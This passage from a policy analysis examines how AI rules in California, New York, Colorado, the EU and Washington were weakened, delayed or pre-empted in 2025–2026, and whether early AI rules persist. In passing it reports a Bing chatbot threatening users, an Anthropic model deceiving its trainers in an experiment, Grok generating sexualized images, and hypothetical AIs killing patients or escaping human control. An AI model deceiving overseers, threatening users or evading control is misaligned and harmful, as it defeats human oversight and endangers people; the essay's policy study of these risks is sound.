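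New York's RAISE Act was similarly cut back within a single year. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's usual one. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

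The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Illinois also passed a bill in spring 2026 on frontier models, the industry's term for the most advanced ones. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared state bills up to that June. It found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do had become law.

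SB 1047 was never law, so SB 53 is not the return of a weakened rule. It looks more like the rejected proposals in Freitas-Groff's study, which often passed later in weaker form. But SB 53 can also count as a replacement for Biden's executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Eight months after Trump revoked the order, California imposed a narrower reporting duty with the same computing threshold. That would match the pattern in telecoms, where states wrote their own rules after the federal government dropped its rules.

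### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, dealt with discrimination more than catastrophe. It required companies that use AI in decisions on matters such as hiring, loans and housing to take reasonable care against bias, assess their systems and notify the people affected. Businesses objected to the cost, and in August 2025 the legislature delayed the start of these duties from February 2026 to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the suit. The next month the legislature replaced the act with a law, due to take effect in January 2027, that still requires companies to inform people about automated decisions but drops the general duty of care.

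The smaller law does not count as a return, because it replaced the old one without a gap. If it did count, so would almost every partial rollback, including the 2018 cut to the standards for mid-sized banks.

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Bans on certain uses of AI began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began that August. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late, and the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026. Most high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery start in August 2028.

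Companies had lobbied for a delay, and the Commission had made competitiveness a priority. The duties remain in the law, so the EU could keep to the new dates without another vote. But it can also postpone them again, and companies that expect another delay have less reason to prepare.

The same EU amendments that loosened rules on harms that are hard to see also tightened the act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. This harm had just been in the news because, around New Year 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualized images of women, and some of children.

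### The push to pre-empt state laws

Colorado, California and New York could write their own rules because Congress had not stopped them. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, supporters tried to add a pause on state laws to the annual defense bill, but failed despite a late push from the White House and Republican leaders, according to Roll Call (2025). A draft executive order on the subject leaked on November 20 and then seemed to stall, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

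Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) works indirectly:

- The Justice Department sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- Commerce lists state laws it considers onerous. States on the list lose part of their money from the broadband program that NTIA runs.
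- Other agencies consider whether to withhold grants from states that enforce such laws.
- The FCC considers a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- White House advisers draft a bill for Congress to pre-empt conflicting state laws.

The FCC's part may be the weakest. The commission lost in court when it tried to bar state net neutrality laws, and nobody has shown that Congress gave it power over AI models. The grants provide more leverage, as California's dispute over broadband money suggests.

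The order cites Colorado's act as a bad example. It also says the bill for Congress must not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. That exception matters because some of the state laws that most clearly followed injuries protect children. In October 2025, after the suicides of several teenagers who had confided in chatbots, California required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about killing themselves.

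The order did not stop states from regulating AI. In June, six months after Trump's warning, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that state regulation was increasing.

### From ten years to narrower bills

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) judged that its wording could override three state laws on frontier developers. In return, the draft would have set federal duties for developers and written CAISI into law. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

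A time limit would make this kind of pre-emption easier to reverse than an ordinary statute. When the three years ended, state laws still on the books would probably become enforceable again without a new vote, as the old limits on FBI record demands did in 2020.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version on July 23, with two more sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents it as a national, risk-based framework for developing and deploying frontier models. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, praised the bill's narrower pre-emption and strong auditing. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced and is still there, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

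By September, Senate negotiators were working on their own draft. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Like the backers of many defeated referendum proposals, supporters of pre-emption lost, soon tried again and asked for less. They have not yet won a vote in both chambers.

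### The Anthropic draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

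The damage thresholds match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define which dangers a company must plan for, so setting them high does little harm. The draft would use them to determine when the government may act, and the word "imminent" could prevent it from acting on a model whose dangers are likely but months away. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the government would have to prove its case in court and that evaluators would not need a license.

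Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The government restricted two models by letter in its June directive, which gives that argument some support. Whether the draft would take away such powers depends on how it treats existing export law.

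Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had been advocating for months into legal language, and that it left out some of what Anthropic would eventually like to see passed. Some newer proposals were not ready for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company that circulates a bill is understood to be asking for it, so lawmakers may treat the draft as a starting point for bargaining. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

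### Washington in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs. Democrats take over both chambers in January. Any bill that has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, dies and has to be reintroduced. Trump can veto what the new Congress passes, and the Senate filibuster remains. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

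The White House still relies on the voluntary framework. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which will consult groups including companies, consumers and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report, until around the beginning of February, and part of its job is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

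### Causes and a first count

The table includes SB 1047 and the RAISE Act for comparison, although neither was a rule that lawmakers weakened after it took effect. Most changes had several causes, and the last column gives the most visible ones.

| Rule or bill | What it lost | What came back, and when | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Compulsory reporting, January 2025 | Narrower state duty after 8 months; voluntary federal testing after 16 months | Loss: election. Federal testing: new model capabilities, with lobbying to shorten it |
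| SB 1047 | The whole bill, September 2024 | Narrower SB 53 after 12 months | Loss: lobbying. SB 53: a second attempt by supporters |
| RAISE Act | Ban on risky releases and larger fines, December 2025 | Nothing | Lobbying |
| Colorado AI Act | General duty of care, May 2026 | Nothing | Lobbying, a lawsuit and federal pressure |
| EU high-risk duties | 12 to 16 months of application | Due December 2027 and August 2028 | Lobbying and late standards |

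None of these losses or returns followed a disaster. Harm to identifiable people did lead to new rules on chatbots and sexual images, but those rules did not replace any that governments had removed. New capabilities also played a part, which has no close equivalent in the earlier cases. AI models improved enough in 16 months to change the policy of an administration that had campaigned against the 2023 order, whereas chemical plants gained no new capabilities between 2019 and 2024.

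Only three of the five were binding rules that governments weakened after adopting them: the reporting duty, the Colorado act and the EU's high-risk duties, if a delay counts as weakening. None of the three has come back at the same level of government. By the interval method used for the nine American rules, zero out of three is consistent with a return rate from 0 to 54 percent. If SB 53 counts as a replacement for Biden's order, the rate is one in three, with an interval of 4 to 82 percent.

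The record is also too short to show whether the lost rules will return, or whether SB 53 and the surviving federal testing will last. It covers about three years, and the oldest of these three losses is less than two years old. Among the nine American rules, only net neutrality had returned that quickly. Freitas-Groff followed policies for decades, and even a 20-year follow-up of Biden's order would run until 2043.

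## Whether early AI choices are hard to undo

An early choice about AI can be hard to undo because the law is hard to change, or because a change in the law would come too late to reverse what AI has already done. The histories of banks, telephone networks and chemical plants are fairly good evidence of how hard laws are to change, but much weaker evidence of whether AI's effects can be reversed. People on several sides of the AI debate fail to distinguish the two problems.

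### Who expects early choices to last

In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, and that this flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes" after they have committed money and formed habits. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses the passage to explain why the Senate's first AI hearings deserve study. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, concludes that the timing of AI rules matters as much as their content. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), on AI policy in Africa, warns that infrastructure and governance arrangements are difficult to reverse once established. Other countries are also writing many of the rules that affect Africa, and African parliaments cannot repeal them.

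*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against dropping safety rules to win the AI race and fixing the problems afterwards. The argument is most urgent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If an AGI had dangerous abilities and unintended goals, nobody could recall, patch or contain it after release. The paper therefore describes rules made beforehand as "our only opportunity to shape AGI development before it escapes human control". This argument depends on the harm being permanent, so it would hold even if legislatures could easily change their AI laws.

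Critics of early regulation worry that mistakes in the law will become permanent. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) repeats a warning by Carvão, Atir and colleagues that "prescriptive mandates risk freezing early assumptions into law". Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, write that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". They want governments to spend heavily now on the ability to understand and regulate AI, but hold off on burdensome rules until the need is clear.

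In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that governments don't have to choose between acting too early and waiting too long. They have more than one chance, because people can change regulations as they learn. As an example of an early mistake, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser cite officials who worried that steam train passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. But they concede that institutions favor stability, so rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited.

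If laws do persist, persistence increases both the benefits of good laws and the harms of bad ones, so it gives no reason by itself to act early or to wait. It would favor acting early if lawmakers removed bad rules more readily than good ones, but the case histories give little sign that they do. Revising a law is easier than making sure that evidence drives the revision. Companies push hardest against the duties that cost them most, whether or not those duties work. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators attributed the EU's decision to reopen its AI Act to pressure from the Trump administration.

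### Which AI choices would be hard to reverse

The answer depends heavily on the legal instrument.

| Early choice | What undoing it takes | What happened to a similar choice |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | One signature | Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months |
| Voluntary testing agreement | Either side can leave | Federal testing of AI models survived the change of president |
| State law | The legislature and usually the governor | Colorado replaced its AI act after two years |
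| EU regulation | The Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | They postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but kept them |
| Federal statute imposing duties | Both chambers, usually with 60 senators, and the president | Much of Dodd-Frank is intact after 16 years |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, with no end date | The same | A 1978 ban on state regulation of airline fares and routes is still in force |
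| Federal ban on state AI laws for three years | Nothing, unless Congress extends it | Congress has extended expiring surveillance powers 16 times |

Most of the AI choices that governments have made so far are in the upper rows and have been easy to undo. Congress has not yet made the hardest kind to reverse, a broad ban on state laws. Winter and Bullock opposed the ten-year ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 partly because it would have been hard to undo. They argued that Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or fill the gap with its own rules. They also say that Congress had never before barred states from regulating a new technology without first deciding how the federal government would treat it. They propose overriding state laws one subject at a time, for instance by replacing state disclosure laws in the same bill that creates a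 federal one. The three-year limit in the House draft that Roll Call described would also reduce this risk, though the surveillance record suggests that a temporary measure can last for decades.

Ragusa and Birkhead found that laws are most likely to be repealed in their first ten years. A federal AI law passed in 2027 would therefore be most vulnerable until 2037, a period that may include most of the years that matter for AI. Even then the risk of outright repeal would be small, since they counted only 89 major repeals in 135 years. Less visible changes are a bigger threat. Congress has set fines to zero while keeping the duties they enforced, and legislators in Colorado and Europe postponed start dates before companies had to comply.

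The increasing returns that Pierson describes would protect a rule only after companies had adapted to it. Winter and Bullock point out that California's SB 53 mostly requires documents that the leading developers were already publishing, so those companies had less adapting to do. That should make the law fairly durable, but it also means the law changes little. Disclosure duties also outlasted stricter ones in telecoms and chemicals.

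### Does AI's prominence make its rules less secure?

Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence of policies to fading interest, so policies on a subject that stays in the news should persist less. In his post *How long do policy changes matter?*, he reports that policies likely to attract more interest after the vote were less persistent. He calls the difference modest but thinks it could matter in extreme cases. AI may be one, since interest in it will probably grow as the systems become more capable. AI rules are also like the less persistent policies in that lawmakers can adjust them by degree, for example by changing a computing threshold, a deadline or a fine as a compromise.

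Losing sides in AI politics have tried again sooner than towns did after failed land conservation votes in the study by Gill and colleagues. Supporters of overriding state AI laws made at least four attempts in the 16 months after May 2025. The backers of SB 1047 won a narrower law a year after the bill was vetoed.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes forecasts in which AI slowly takes power from a passive public. The paper lists lock-in among the social mechanisms involved, but also protest and counter-protest, which can make a trend branch or reverse. The argument is theoretical and supported by historical analogies, so it gives little evidence of how often reversals would happen.

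AI's prominence should also make losses less permanent. Coffee's account of banking rules depends on the public losing interest while the industry keeps lobbying, and the public may not lose interest in AI. But even if voters stay interested in AI, most will forget details such as whether a developer has three days or 15 to report an incident long before the companies do. The technical parts of an AI law may therefore weaken the way Coffee expects, even if its best-known duties last.

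### Rules that go out of date

A law can stay in force after it stops mattering. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate digital home taping. Winter and Bullock cite it as a failed attempt to regulate in advance, because personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The act is still law 34 years later, so a study that counted only whether policies were in force would record it as a success.

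Their main AI example is the $100 million minimum training cost in SB 1047. In January 2025, a few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, though the full cost was higher because that figure leaves out earlier research and failed runs. The statutory threshold would still have missed a model that the bill's drafters probably wanted to cover, and changing the threshold would have taken another bill.

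Early AI rules are more likely to stay too narrow than too strict, at least where the affected companies are rich. Critics of early rules usually warn about excessive strictness, but rich companies will try to remove a rule that burdens them for no good reason. A rule that has become too narrow has few opponents, because the companies it no longer covers are content. Small firms have less influence, so they could be stuck with a costly rule for longer.

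Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count, since it can update a definition faster than Congress can amend a statute. But agencies can be slow too, as EPA was with its chemical accident rule, and after *Loper Bright* Congress would have to explicitly give the agency the power to update the definition. Winter and Bullock also acknowledge that their approach moves the decision to unelected officials.

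### Building the capacity to regulate first

Building capacity takes time, so a government that starts hiring experts, setting up secure testing and learning to handle company secrets only when a danger is obvious will be years late. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, better pay for government specialists, and more testing of models. These measures place little burden on developers. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

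*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives another reason to start by requiring disclosure. It distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Some politicians and researchers want strong evidence of harm before they accept costly rules, but companies hold much of that evidence and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A government that waits for evidence without requiring disclosure may wait a long time, so the decision to wait partly sustains itself. The paper compares calls to wait for evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' calls for more research, which they used to delay rules. The comparison is unfair to some people who ask for evidence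 in good faith, as the paper partly concedes, but the point about disclosure doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Past cases support the disclosure part of this program better than the rest. Regulators can lose capacity even when no rule is repealed, as the staff cuts in chemical security and financial regulation showed. An AI testing office could lose its capacity in a single budget.

Waiting to keep options open also carries a political risk. The government may know in 2030 which rule it needs and still lack 60 votes in the Senate. One remedy Winter and Bullock suggest is the "if-then" rule, which lawmakers pass early but which takes effect only after a specified event, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of skill. But until that event, nobody has had to meet the rule's duties, and duties of that kind have been the easiest to remove. Companies that see the trigger approaching would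 also have a strong reason to lobby for a higher one.

Light rules might make strict ones easier to pass later, or use up the political will for them. MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, looked for evidence and found it inconclusive. The best study he found was a 1983 analysis of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. Its results were mixed, and it concerned individuals, who may behave differently from legislatures. Both outcomes occurred after Hurricane Sandy, when the phone carriers' voluntary agreement first headed off an FCC rule and later became the basis of one.

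### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people who want strict AI rules expect a "warning shot", a smaller AI disaster that frightens governments into preventing a larger one. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this is a fantasy. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have stopped following the story, and some don't believe the finding.

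Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognize it quickly and can see what to do next. Otherwise, the usual result is confusion. One of Elmore's examples is an experiment in which an Anthropic model deceived its trainers. Safety researchers had long said such a result would be alarming, but when it came they argued over whether it counted. In the comments, a reader quotes the writer Gwern, who says a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A failed attempt by a weak system will look like a harmless bug to anyone who was not already worried.

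This fits Birkland's finding that disasters change policy mostly when an organized group is ready to use them, and it fits what has happened with AI so far. With Grok's sexualized images, anyone could see the harm, everyone knew which chatbot had caused it, and the remedy was obvious. The EU agreed on a ban within about five months. California's law on companion chatbots similarly followed teenage suicides. An AI that quietly evaded its developer's control would meet none of Elmore's three conditions unless somebody had explained the danger in advance. MichaelDickens suggests that light rules could help, because required test reports and protected whistleblowers would reveal alarming behavior.

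A clear warning still might not produce a lasting rule. Hurricane Katrina showed the need for backup power at cell sites, but the FCC's national rule requiring it never took effect. In the count of nine American rules, weakened rules returned no more often after a second disaster than without one. Disasters can also lead lawmakers to loosen rules, as mass shootings did with gun laws in states with Republican legislatures. After a cyberattack by a foreign AI, for example, a government might loosen the rules on its own developers to help them catch up.

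### Where past cases may mislead

In every historical case, a government could still pass laws after the disaster, so the cases cannot include the outcome that worries Abiri most, an AI escaping control for good. Whether that could happen is a question about technology that more banking or railway cases would not answer.

Less extreme harms can also be permanent. In March 2023 someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model, and developers soon built many others from it. A rule passed the next month could have restricted later releases but could not have recalled the copies. By contrast, a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Early rules therefore matter more for publishing a model's weights than for uses such as screening job applicants, where a legislature can correct a mistake for later applicants.

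Abiri goes further and says that precautionary rules have few downsides even if AGI never arrives. That claim is harder to defend if laws persist, because unnecessary rules would persist too. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the cost of Dodd-Frank to small banks. The claim therefore depends on legislators designing the rules well, which is what critics trust them least to do.

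A lost AI rule might also return only after the technology has changed. The EPA took four years and three months to bring back its chemical rule, which is longer than the whole period since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An early loss could therefore matter a great deal even if every lost rule eventually returned. But fast change also reopens questions that would otherwise have stayed closed, as it did with Trump's 2026 order on advanced models.

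A handful of very rich developers can organize more easily than thousands of chemical plants, which should make strict AI rules less secure. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often serves the companies it regulates. If that holds for AI, the most durable rules would be those that keep smaller rivals out, such as an expensive license. SB 53 avoids this by exempting companies with less revenue from most of its duties. However, AI developers are less united than banks were in 2023. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against Trump's order.

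Competition between countries probably makes lost rules harder to restore. Nobody opposed better brakes for oil trains by arguing that China would get ahead, but American officials and companies constantly make that kind of argument about AI, as Abiri documents. China also adjusts its rules with this competition in mind. In 2023 it dropped a plan to license every public chatbot but kept security reviews, one of which delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

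Abiri answers that leads in AI are too short to be worth the sacrifice. In a popular user ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. When rivals are only months apart, dropping a rule brings little lasting advantage, but a six-month review could also erase a company's whole lead. Rules that several countries adopt together would avoid this problem, but any one country would find them harder to restore after the agreement broke down.

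### How many extra years does an early rule buy?

Suppose lawmakers narrowly pass an AI rule today. Adding up the persistence effect for each later year gives the expected number of extra years in force. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- **Persistence.** AI rules last as well as the state referendum policies that Freitas-Groff studied.
- **Shape.** The gap between passing and failing starts at 100 percentage points, falls to 50 after 50 years and is about 40 after a century. The curve below is a rough fit to his published figures, and he did not publish it himself.
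- **Obsolescence.** After five years the technology has changed so much that the rule has no effect, even if it is still law.
- **Equal years.** Each year in force is worth the same.

The gap after *t* years is then

gap(*t*) = 0.40 + 0.60 × e^(−*t*/28),

and

extra years = gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(*T*),

where *T* is the number of years before the rule becomes obsolete. For the first five years the gaps are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90, which add up to 4.7 extra years. Without obsolescence, the total over a century would be about 56. (Freitas-Groff's estimate of at least 100 years also counts what happens after the first century.) Obsolescence removes more than 90 percent of the benefit. It also brings the answer back to roughly the five years that campaigners used to assume, although they were thinking of politics and the limit here comes from technology. In *How long do policy changes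 matter?*, Freitas-Groff raises this possibility himself, noting that technology may end a policy's usefulness before politics does.

The assumption about persistence is doubtful for AI, so the table adds two invented alternatives in which the gap keeps halving.

| How fast the gap shrinks | Extra years if obsolete after 5 years | If obsolete after 20 years | If useful for a century |
|---|---|---|---|
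| As in the referendums | 4.7 | 16.4 | 56 |
| Halves every ten years | 4.1 | 10.4 | 13.9 |
| Halves every two years | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The slowest and fastest rates give answers that differ by a factor of more than 20 over a century, but only a little more than two over five years. People who expect AI to change everything soon therefore have less reason than others to argue about whether laws last for generations, and more reason to care about delay. If the useful period ends five years from now whatever happens, a rule passed two years from now can be in force for at most three years of that period.

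Obsolescence is itself uncertain, and a small chance of a long useful life counts for a lot. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the rule is obsolete after five years and a 10 percent chance that it stays useful for a century. On the referendum curve the expected gain is

0.9 × 4.7 + 0.1 × 56 = 9.8 years,

and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful rule, which is why critics can reasonably worry about a mistake that will probably not last.

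The assumption that all years matter equally is the least realistic for anyone who fears a single catastrophe. If all the danger came in the fourth year, only the gap in that year would matter. Passing the rule now would raise the chance of having it then by 92 percentage points on the referendum curve, but by only 25 points if the gap halves every two years. In the second case, most of the protection would depend on supporters defending the rule, or winning it again, during the three years in between.
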